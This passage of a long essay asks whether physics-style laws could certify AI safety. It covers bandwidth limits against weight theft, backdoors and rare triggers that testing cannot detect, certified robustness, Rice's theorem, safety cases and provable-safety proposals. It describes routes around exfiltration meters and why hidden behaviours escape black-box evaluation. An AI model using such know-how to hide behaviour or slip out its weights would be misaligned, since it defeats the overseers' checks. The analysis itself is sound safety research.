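3. The program copies these changes into memory.

The universal Turing machine Schuurmans chose has 15 states and two symbols. One state does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, so the model receives only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29 with random sampling turned off, and every reply was correct. Since each cycle matches one step of the Turing machine, the system will match it for any number of steps.

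Twenty-nine tests thus proved a claim about infinitely many computations by a very large network, without anyone examining its weights. This was possible only because the surrounding program restricts which prompts reach the model. The tests don't show what the model does with any other prompt, and Schuurmans found its behavior brittle. He avoided instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else" because he couldn't get the model to follow them reliably.

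This universality limits what anyone can certify. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can decide whether a program will ever stop. So no general method can decide, from the memory's starting contents, whether Schuurmans's system will ever write a particular sentence to memory. This result requires unlimited memory, which no real system has, but even a one-terabyte memory has $2^{8 \times 10^{12}}$ possible contents, too many to check one by one. Proofs about particular starting contents, or about more restricted systems, remain possible.

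One could object that the surrounding program does some of the computation. Schuurmans limited that program to simple text matching, which can't produce universality by itself. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) still treats the dependence on a surrounding program as a weakness of the earlier result, and argues that a model doesn't need external memory because generating text and reading it back is enough. With or without external memory, the long computation passes through text, so the opaque depth is still that of a single forward pass.

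### A wider boundary with a meter on it

Perry corrected Kelvin's estimate by allowing for heat from the Earth's deep interior. A developer who wants to keep a bound can likewise place a tool inside the boundary and prove the bound for the model and tool together. The developer can instead leave the tool outside and control what crosses the boundary.

For search, a developer could replace the live web with a fixed collection of documents. Any claim about what the training data lacked would then also have to be true of that collection. For the job applications, the software that removes names would have to process the search results too. Programs' running time is easy to limit, but even one second allows billions of steps, far too many to keep a calculation shallow.

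A meter works best when the forbidden event needs far more of what it measures than normal use does. Stealing a large model's weights is one example. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the only line out of the data centre carries at most one megabyte per second. A full copy takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. If security staff check the line once a day and can shut it down, a thief can take at most 86.4 gigabytes, less than 9% of the total, before they look.

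Anthropic announced a control of this type in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules. It called its limits on outgoing bandwidth "preliminary" and said it expected to make them low enough that even an attacker who had broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights undetected. The company also reported that it had to find out how data was leaving its systems when it introduced the limits. This knowledge is useful because a bound on total outflow must cover every route by which data can leave.

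Such a limit gives less protection against theft of a rough copy, which at two bits per weight instead of 16 is only 125 gigabytes and takes about a day and a half to send. Normal use may also require a higher limit. One megabyte per second carries roughly 250,000 tokens of text each second, and if a popular service needed a hundred times as much, the full terabyte could leave in under three hours.

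A thief could carry the weights out without using the network, since a one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. In the report that accompanied its announcement, Anthropic lists physical attacks and compromised employee devices among the routes it considered. It excludes sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers from the scope of the standard it was applying. It also says it may eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

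A bandwidth limit slows bulk copying, but it doesn't stop small transfers or restrict what the model writes or does over the same line. A 100-kilobyte description of a secret training method gets out in a tenth of a second, and a page of instructions for making a poison in about three thousandths of a second. A model that attacks another company's computers needs to send only commands, not its own weights.

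The boundary may not be where the system's operators believe it is. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a misconfiguration had connected several supposedly isolated tests of its models to the internet.

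## How tight a guarantee can be without looking inside the network

A large number of parts doesn't by itself rule out simple laws for networks. The air in a bicycle tyre has about a hundred billion times as many molecules as a trillion-weight model has weights, but physicists can ignore the individual molecules because nearly every arrangement of them behaves the same way. This isn't true of trained weights, which limits what anyone can guarantee about a network without looking inside it.

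### Why a few totals describe a gas

Suppose each molecule in a box is equally likely to be in the left half or the right half. With 100 molecules, the left half holds between 40 and 60 of them in about 96% of arrangements. With $10^{23}$ molecules, the share on the left typically differs from one half by about a trillionth. Someone who knows only the energy, the volume and the number of molecules can therefore predict the pressure, because almost every arrangement with those totals produces the same pressure, which physicists call typicality.

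*Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics* estimates that the exceptions make up about $10^{-10^{20}}$ of all the states with a given energy. These exceptions include the fluctuations in which entropy falls.

Only the conserved totals matter. Igelspacher, Tumulka and Vogel (2026), in *Grand-Canonical Typicality*, work this out for chemical reactions. If molecules A and B can combine into C, the number of A molecules can change, but the number of A plus the number of C is conserved, and so is the number of A minus the number of B. These two quantities and the energy fix the equilibrium.

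Typicality can fail in physics too. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) gives the example of a simple model of a magnet at a low enough temperature with no outside field. In half of its typical states most atomic spins point up, and in the other half most point down. Both halves have the same energy, so a physicist also has to measure the direction. One extra measurement is enough for a magnet, but nobody knows how many a trained network would need.

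### Trained weights are selected for what they do

A network is most like a gas before training, when its weights are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for calculating such a network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs through it. The method tracks the average, the spread and a few finer statistics of the activations from layer to layer. It doesn't need to know what individual neurons do, because neurons in a random network have no learned function. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat ordinary sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, and its advantage grew as the event being estimated became rarer.

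Training changes this by moving the weights to a rare setting that performs a task. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates a chance of about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ that random starting weights would behave almost exactly like the trained version of Pythia 31M, a small language model.

Carnot's limit applies to a steam engine even though its atoms are in a very rare arrangement, so rarity alone would not rule out a similar bound for networks. The problem is that networks with the same overall properties, such as size, architecture and average error, can behave differently. Suppose two models give the same answers except on one prompt in a million, where one of them does something disastrous. Their error rates differ by at most one in a million, and a test of 10,000 random prompts has a 99% chance of showing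 no difference.

Differences of this kind also arise by accident. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that the same training procedure can produce models that do equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in use. Its examples come from computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records.

A few weights can also matter far more than the rest, whereas no single molecule matters to a gas. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set a few previously identified weights of the language model OLMo-7B to zero. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between at each step, rose from 9.59 to 42,024. They found no such effect in five other models, but they had chosen those models' weights only by size, so they may have missed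 critical ones. Most weights are much less important. The paper cites earlier work in which researchers removed 30–50% of a model's weights without retraining before its performance collapsed.

### Regularities in training

Training might still follow laws of its own. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a "mechanics" of learning is emerging and point out that researchers can measure every weight and every training step. The error of large models falls along a smooth curve as their size, data and computing power grow. Under plain gradient descent, the curvature of the error typically rises to about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and stays there. Networks with different architectures often learn similar internal representations.

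This is good evidence that trained networks are not arbitrary. But Simon and colleagues say the theory aims more at accurate average-case predictions than at rigorous worst-case bounds, and a law for average error does not determine how a network behaves on one prompt in a million. They also say the theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own.

The volume hypothesis is closer to typicality. It holds that the probability of training producing a given kind of low-error network is roughly proportional to the share of weight space that kind occupies. If so, most low-error networks would resemble the one training produces. Scherlis and Belrose think the strictest version is probably false for real networks, but their measurements fit a looser version, because networks that generalized badly occupied less weight space. Even the strict version would not cover cases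 where a developer deliberately trains a hidden behavior into a model.

Other recent work follows particular behaviors through reinforcement learning. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics. If a behavior appears in a fraction $\pi$ of the model's answers, and those answers earn an average advantage $\bar A$ in reward over other answers to the same prompts, then each batch of training raises the logarithm of the behavior's weight by

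$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar A,$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training procedure. With the same advantage, a behavior in 20% of answers gets 100 times the push of one in 0.2%. Using both quantities predicted the outcome of training better than using the starting frequency alone.

A behavior can also spread without being rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulated policy that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depended only on a hidden measure of quality, yet a trait that tended to accompany high quality became more common, and one that tended to accompany poor quality became rarer.

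These equations are useful for predicting common habits, but much less so for a behavior triggered by a rare phrase. If the phrase never comes up in training, $\pi$ is zero, and the equation predicts that this training will neither strengthen nor remove the behavior.

### What tests alone can establish

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how many tests it takes to find a behavior of this kind. If a random test input triggers it with probability $\varepsilon$, finding it with probability at least $1-\eta$ takes about

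$$\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

tests, where $\eta$ now stands for the chance of missing it. For a one-in-a-million trigger and 99% confidence, that is 4.6 million. Choosing each test in light of earlier answers doesn't help in the worst case, where the triggers are scattered as if at random, because $m$ tests then find one with probability at most $m\varepsilon$. Real triggers may leave clues, so a clever search can do better than this, but a tester can't count on it.

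Looking inside the network can help. Srivastava considers a probe that reads a model's activations and reports whether a trigger is present. If the probe is right 90% of the time both with and without a trigger, about 62,000 samples are enough to estimate the model's risk in use to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. That number doesn't depend on how rare the trigger was in testing. However, the comparison with outside testing favors the probe, because the probe is given samples from actual use, where triggers may be common, and the outside tester is not. Someone also has to build the probe and establish its accuracy.

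Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide a behavior in it that no efficient test of its answers can detect, and that for some kinds of model no efficient test of the weights can detect it either.

### A guarantee from adding noise

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) presents a well-known guarantee that needs no knowledge of a network's weights, architecture or training. The method is meant to protect image classifiers against changes too small for a person to notice. It adds random noise to every pixel, runs the network on the result, repeats this many times, and returns the most common answer.

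Suppose there are two possible answers and the winner gets a share $p$ of the votes. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Then no change to the image shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left, which is 2.33 for $p = 0.99$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the safe radius is 1.16.

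The proof looks for the worst network that could have produced the vote:

1. Changing the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$ without altering its shape.
2. Many networks would give the winning answer on a share $p$ of the original cloud. The one that loses the most votes after the move divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$.
3. On the moved cloud, that network still gives the winning answer with probability $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma)$, where $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the length of the change.
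4. This is more than one half as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is less than $R$.

In the example, a change of length 1 leaves the winner with at least 63% of the vote, and a change of length 1.16 could bring it down to 50%.

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues also proved that this radius is the best possible. For any longer change, some network would produce the observed vote on the original image but a different result on the changed one. To certify a change longer than $R$, a tester must therefore know something about the network besides the vote.

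In practice the tester doesn't know $p$ exactly and has to estimate it by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the certified radius at 99.9% confidence is 1.23. Testing 100,000 copies, again with no disagreement, raises it only to 1.91.

On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in a thousand categories, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, and for 12% at a radius of 3. Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change one pixel from black to white, or a thousand pixels by about 3% of the full range each.

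The method is still in use, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that it applies to any classifier without modification. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that it still takes thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image and has a small chance of certifying an image wrongly. *LipNeXt* offers a certificate without that chance of error for networks with billions of weights, but only by building them so that a small change in the input can't change the output much. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) adds that the method's guarantee covers only the noisy vote, not the original network, so a company that certifies the vote must also deploy it.

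However, small changes to an input are a poor model of danger. Like a built-in symmetry, the certificate shows only that the answer stays the same, and that answer may be wrong. An attacker can also make changes larger than the certified radius. A white sticker covering 100 black pixels is a change of length at least 10, far outside the radius of 1.16, yet a person might not find it suspicious. The model fits language even less well, because adding "not" to an instruction is a small edit that reverses its meaning, while two requests for the same poison may have no words in common.

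### Shorter proofs from understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much looking inside a network can add to a proof about its performance. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all.

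The models had learned to give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copy what they attended to. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use this knowledge to varying degrees, each giving a guaranteed minimum for a model's average accuracy. They also checked the approach on 604 models trained on lists of other lengths.

| Proof | Operations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
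|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the paths through the model separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how it compares and copies numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without using the fact that some parts barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

Proofs that used more understanding of the model were generally shorter, but they guaranteed less because the explanation left out part of what the model does. Among proofs of the same length, guarantees were tighter when the explanation fitted the model more closely. Gross and colleagues call some of these relationships suggestive, and the task is tiny. Checking every input requires no understanding of the model, but it is infeasible for a chatbot. Even a guarantee of 99.92% average accuracy would allow about 13,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, without showing which inputs they were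 on.

The main obstacle to short proofs was the small errors, with no known pattern, that come from approximating weight matrices. In the real model these errors mostly don't accumulate, but without an explanation of why, a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst way. For one product of several matrices, this made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless.

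Researchers have since extended the method to networks that do modular addition or combine the elements of a group. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using it to grade explanations of a network by the guarantees they support. In these early studies, people had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a tool that describes activity in many layers with a single list of features. For a language model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories, the resulting bound was informative within a single layer but vacuous for the whole model. Much of the error came from features interacting at the same neuron. A list of features, which is the goal of enumerative safety, doesn't describe these interactions. Training the crosscoder to reduce them helped. When the researchers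 kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, this crosscoder retained 63% of the performance of its full description, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could treat unexplained errors as typical instead of assuming the worst about them. Wilson Wu and colleagues already estimate outputs this way for random networks. Treating errors as typical would make the bounds much tighter, but it would again assume, as physicists do about molecules, that whatever nobody has examined behaves like most of the possibilities. If someone had trained a network to hide a behavior, this assumption would be most likely to fail in the unexamined part.

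## Whether dangerous behavior is the kind of quantity a law could forbid

A guarantee that works without inspecting a network needs a quantity to count, as Dowell counted energy in refusing the generator. Nobody has found a comparable way to count deception or harm. Better measurements would remove only some of the obstacles, because harm depends partly on things outside the network.

### Four conditions for a lawlike quantity

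Energy can support an impossibility claim because it meets four conditions:

1. The state of the system fixes it. Two identical batteries with the same charge hold the same energy, whoever owns them.
2. It adds up when systems combine, or at least cannot grow unnoticed. Two batteries that hold 60 kilowatt-hours each hold 120 together, however someone wires them.
3. A law governs it, whatever the details of the system.
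4. The forbidden event needs more of it than the system has.

The table tests energy and seven other candidates.

| Candidate | Fixed by the state | Adds up when systems combine | Law holds whatever the details | Dangerous acts need more than is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely, since a harmful answer takes no more energy than a harmless one |
| Symmetry of output | Yes | Survives if every part has it | Yes, for any weights | Only acts that break the symmetry, such as favouring the first candidate |
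| Serial depth | Yes | Depths in series add | Yes, as an upper bound | Unproved for any real harmful act |
| Bits about a secret | Only given how the secret and the data arose | Grows by at most the number of bits added | Yes | Yes for a random key, no for chemistry |
| Departure from a reference | Yes, given the reference and the prompt | Factors multiply from step to step | Yes | Only if the reference almost never does them |
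| General capability | No, it also depends on tools and prompting | No known rule | No | Yes, for difficult acts |
| Harm | No | No | No | No amount to compare |
| Deception | Perhaps, if someone could read a model's beliefs | No | No | No amount to compare |

The first five candidates obey laws, but those laws permit most of the acts people worry about. The last three are closer to those worries, but no known law covers any of them.

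Energy is the extreme case. By Landauer's bound, 1,000 watts at room temperature is enough to erase about $3.5 \times 10^{23}$ bits a second. A current AI chip that draws about this much power performs a few thousand trillion arithmetic operations a second. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, the bound would allow roughly 100,000 times as many operations. A power limit restricts today's chips only because they are so inefficient, and better chips would do more computation within the same limit.

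### Harm depends on who is asking

Suppose a doctor trying to prevent an accident and a poisoner each ask a chatbot, in the same words, how much of a common heart drug would be fatal. Both get the same answer from the same model. Any number calculated from the model's weights, input and output is therefore the same in both conversations. The harm differs, so it can't be calculated from those three things alone.

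We could widen the system to include the model, the person asking and the possible victim. The state of that larger system might determine the harm, but a law about it would have to hold no matter what people did with the model's answer.

David Dalrymple and colleagues draw a similar distinction in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative guarantees. Without a model of the world, a proof can cover only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, while people usually care about the outcomes. Even complete knowledge of the laws of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on how human cells happen to be built. People also disagree about whether some borderline cases count as harm.

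Deception comes closer to being a property of the model. When a model writes that a closed bridge is open, the statement is a lie if the model represents the bridge as closed, and a mistake if its information is out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a related rule, that an AI must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Checking it would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. A law like those in physics was supposed to make such microscopic knowledge unnecessary.

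### Harmless parts can make a harmful whole

Information about a secret is not always additive, because two agents can have more of it together than the sum of what each has alone. Suppose one agent has a list of 128 random coin flips, and another has a secret 128-bit key with each bit reversed wherever the matching coin landed heads. Either list alone is a run of random bits that carries no information about the key, but together they determine all 128 bits.

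The total can still grow by at most the number of bits the second agent contributes, which gives an auditor something to measure. Harm has no known limit of this kind. The answers to ten ordinary questions, each put to a different model, could add up to a plan that any of the models would have refused to write.

This matters for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends dividing a large AI deployment into subsystems and judging what each could do alone, then what they could do together. Suppose there are 100 subsystems, each with at most a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe alone. The chance that at least one of them does so is then at most one in 1,000. But this bound leaves out catastrophes that require two or more subsystems, and there are 4,950 pairs and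 161,700 groups of three to consider.

Risks of different kinds raise the same problem. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) include a separate claim, which an engineer adding up energies would not need, that individually acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable total. They expect developers to support it mainly with outside assessments.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

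Some researchers go further and argue that no method could certify an AI system as safe. They usually start from Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem. It covers any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. "Never prints a recipe for nerve gas" is such a property, while "has fewer than 100 lines of code" is not. Rice proved that, for any such property, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether the program has it.

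Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, give an informal version of the proof:

1. Suppose a checker takes the code of any program and always returns the right verdict, "aligned" or "misaligned".
2. Someone writes a program that contains a copy of the checker and runs it on the program's own code.
3. If the verdict is "aligned", the program produces a forbidden output. If the verdict is "misaligned", it behaves perfectly.
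4. The verdict is wrong in both cases, so no such checker exists.

This is a true impossibility claim, and it holds however the checker is built. But it rules out a universal checker, not a dangerous act.

### The 2026 arguments against certification

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) combines Rice's theorem with other results and concludes that a procedure for certifying models as aligned can be any two of sound, complete and tractable, but never all three. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned model, a complete one never rejects an aligned model, and a tractable one finishes in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

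Agarwal grants that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to today's chatbots, because they have fixed input lengths and finite precision. For chatbots, the argument relies instead on a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, which is still unproved, no fast procedure can check every network correctly. A fast procedure might still work for a particular network, just as many large puzzles are easy even though the general problem is hard.

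The other half of the argument is about testing. Agarwal's example is a model with a single weight $\theta$. It takes a number between 0 and 1 as input and outputs 1 when that number is larger than $\theta$. The model counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. Models with $\theta = 0.04$ and $\theta = 0.06$ differ only on inputs between those two values, so any finite set of tests can miss the difference. A sound tester would then have to reject both, even though the first is aligned.

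But anyone who can read the weight can tell the two models apart immediately. The proof assumes that a fast procedure learns about a model only by running it on one input after another, so its limit applies to outside testing and not to inspection. Agarwal's own experiment avoided this limit by using interval bound propagation, which takes a whole range of inputs and calculates the range of values that each layer could produce. On a small network with 32 hidden neurons, it certified regions covering up to 49% of the area where the network was supposed to be safe, and was inconclusive on larger ones. Each certified region contains infinitely many points, so no series of individual tests could cover it.

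Melo and colleagues think a designer can get around Rice's theorem by starting with parts that provably have the desired property, combining them only in ways that preserve it, and making sure that the system always stops. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, answers that this works only for one fixed system. He applies Rice's theorem to programs that rewrite themselves and argues that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. In his view, supervision by a second AI does not help, because a supervisor capable of the job would need a supervisor too. He calls this recurring obstacle an "Expressivity Invariant". Although the name resembles a term from physics, it does not refer to a number that anyone could compute for a system and compare with a limit.

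The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge gives the usual reply to such arguments in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict, even though no checker works for all programs. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* assumed that a superintelligent machine might run any program. CSER points out that its designers could build it to run only certain programs.

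The same reply works for self-modification. A system could be allowed to install a new version of itself only if the version came with a proof that it kept the safety property. A small fixed program could check the proof. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restrictions like this can work, but says that they make the system less general.

CSER is right about the logic, but its reply is more useful to someone designing a new system than to someone with a finished chatbot, because nobody chose the chatbot's weights to make its safety easy to prove. Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether a short proof of the chatbot's safety exists.

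### Systems designed to carry a proof

Melo and colleagues describe a simple design that is aligned by construction. A judging program checks each output, and the system replaces any output the program rejects with a harmless stock answer. This works for any model that always stops, but all the difficulty then lies in writing a judge that can recognize harm.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose a more ambitious plan in *Provably safe systems*. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI tools would turn these into ordinary code with machine-checkable proofs that it meets a specification. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, whose workings seem too messy to verify. Tegmark gives a toy example in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. A network learned to add numbers from examples, an automatic tool extracted its method as Python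 code, and a verification program proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data.

In this plan, special hardware would refuse to run any code without a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro write that such hardware could no more run forbidden code than the universe could run a perpetual motion machine. The comparison holds only while the hardware matches its description. Unlike the conservation of energy, a chip has to be guarded, and Tegmark and Omohundro themselves propose tamper sensors and chips that erase their keys when opened.

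They also argue that proof is the only safe course. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, some violation must be possible, and a powerful AI may find that violation. That is true, but a property that holds can have no proof shorter than checking every possible input, about $10^{470}$ cases for even a 100-token prompt.

Dalrymple and colleagues want three components: a model of the world, a specification of what is safe, and a verifier that connects them. To answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model, they build the model's errors into the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan that provably stays safe for $n$ steps in the model stays safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if $\epsilon$ is one in a million and 37% if it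 is one in a thousand.

They add that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans must predict the world well, so good world models must be possible. This is a reasonable reply for an AI that plans a takeover, but a weaker one for a chatbot whose careless answer happens to reach a poisoner, because the chatbot can contribute to that harm without predicting anything.

Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers verified parts of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they didn't prove that it would land. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, Dickson argues, would require simulating its effects over years on a human body of 36 trillion cells. One of the most advanced simulations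 in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds likens asking for such a proof to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

A comment published with Dickson's essay calls this a straw man. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest something much narrower, a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The commenter has a point. A machine can check whether a sequence matches one on a list by examining only the sequence, but whether a new sequence would make someone ill depends on facts about bodies. Other examples from the two proposals are also checkable, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or a chip that stops working after a fixed date.

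### Excluding something the behavior requires

The best case for a physical style of guarantee rests on counting a resource that a particular harm requires, rather than forbidding the harm directly. Nuclear inspectors already do this, treating 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb. Even if a chatbot explained bomb design perfectly, its user would still need the uranium. Mass suits this kind of limit because it depends only on the state of the material, the masses of separate pieces add up, and cleverness can't create more uranium.

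Safety cases contain similar reasoning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces their formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. For AI, Clymer and colleagues distinguish four types of argument: that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting (inability), that it could not do so given the restrictions around it (control), that it is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it.

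Goemans and colleagues, some of whom worked at what is now the UK AI Security Institute, wrote an inability argument for cyberattacks. They start from risk models, such as one in which an amateur uses the AI to find flaws in critical infrastructure. For each risk model, they choose stand-in tasks, often "capture the flag" exercises in which players break into practice systems. Then they test whether the AI performs these tasks, or helps a person perform them, at the level of a more skilled attacker.

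Goemans and colleagues begin with the easiest attacks and reason that a system unable to help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This treats capability as a single scale, like temperature. But the order of difficulty can differ between people and machines. Computers could multiply twenty-digit numbers decades before they could recognize a cat. The argument also doesn't cover new kinds of attack, which they propose to monitor for after release.

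Clymer and colleagues list six premises of an inability argument. The table compares how well these premises hold for hacking in general and for one act that needs a specific resource, opening a lock whose random 128-bit code the AI has never received.

| Premise | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Entering the random code |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have identified the ways to cause the harm | Plausible for familiar attacks, not for new ones | Holds if the lock has no other way in |
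| A system that fails the stand-in tasks can't carry out those plans | Depends on how closely exercises resemble real targets | Holds, since guessing the code is the real task |
| The system fails the tasks even after training on them | Testable, but no longer true of leading models | Proved, with one chance in $2^{128}$ per guess |
| Such training reliably brings out hidden ability | Good evidence, no proof | Unnecessary, since training on other data can't supply the code |
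| The system stays incapable while in use | Fails if it gains better tools or further training | Fails if the code leaks |
| Testers are about as good as attackers at finding plans | Hard to justify | Needed only for ways around the lock |

Clymer and colleagues single out the last premise as hard to justify, because attackers can combine a model with other software in ways that testers never tried. For the code, the premise concerns only the lock, which engineers can study without understanding the network.

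The two arguments also differ in how long they hold. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability, and that this would stop working once systems crossed dangerous capability thresholds. This has now happened for hacking. AsiaOne reported in October 2026 that Moonshot deliberately weakened the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it, and the model still outperformed its predecessor. The argument based on a random code continues to hold, because a more capable model is no better at guessing the code.

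Its weakness is that it protects only one lock. Preventing any other harmful act this way would require withholding a scarce resource that the act depends on. Some acts have an obvious one, such as uranium for a bomb or bandwidth for stealing a large model's weights. But deception needs only a few words and someone to believe them, so there is nothing comparable to withhold.

### Perpetual motion in arguments about AI

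People on several sides of the AI debate compare their opponents to inventors of perpetual motion machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has used the comparison against vague plans for aligning AI. When a plan is very long and never states its central idea, he suspects its author has added parts until losing track of where the basic difficulty enters, as an inventor loses track of energy in a complicated machine. The difficulty he had in mind was how to get good advice from an AI when nobody can check it.

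Critics replied that no law forbids a solution to alignment. An enormous body of evidence supports thermodynamics, but nothing similar supports the arguments that alignment is hard. Others answered that Yudkowsky was describing how inventors fool themselves, not claiming that such a law exists.

On that narrower reading the comparison is useful. A reader can ask a plan's author for its one essential step, much as Dowell asked Tibbs about his power source. Tibbs's answer showed that his machine could not work. But if the author has no answer, the plan might still work, even though the author has not explained why it would.

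Existing theorems do not fill the gap. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) collected several dozen impossibility results that bear on AI, including Rice's theorem, and found some of them too specific or dependent on unstated assumptions. They also mention constructor theory, a project started by the physicist David Deutsch to restate all of physics in terms of which changes are possible and which are not. It might offer a language for stating a law about networks, but it does not supply the law.

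In November 2025 Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, used the comparison to criticize the promoters of AI. In his post *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*, he imagines the carmakers of 1925 investing heavily in a car that needs no fuel, and calls the promise of superintelligence just as silly. A footnote specifies that he means a "superintelligence singularity", a term that usually refers to runaway self-improvement. Lawrence hopes to find a limit by studying an abstract game in which entropy increases, and has derived a principle like Landauer's from it. He says he has probably made some mathematical errors and that the work is still far from its goal.

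Events since then count against the broader claim. In autumn 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic settled VP versus VNP and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow described on the Computational Complexity blog. Specialists had failed to settle these problems for decades. A fuelless car would violate the conservation of energy on even a short trip, but no known law similarly limits AI to human ability.

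The narrower claim is partly right, because endless improvement would eventually need unlimited energy. But Landauer's bound allows roughly 100,000 times as much computation as today's chips perform on the same power, and better algorithms can achieve more with each operation. A system could therefore become far more capable than any person long before it approached this limit.
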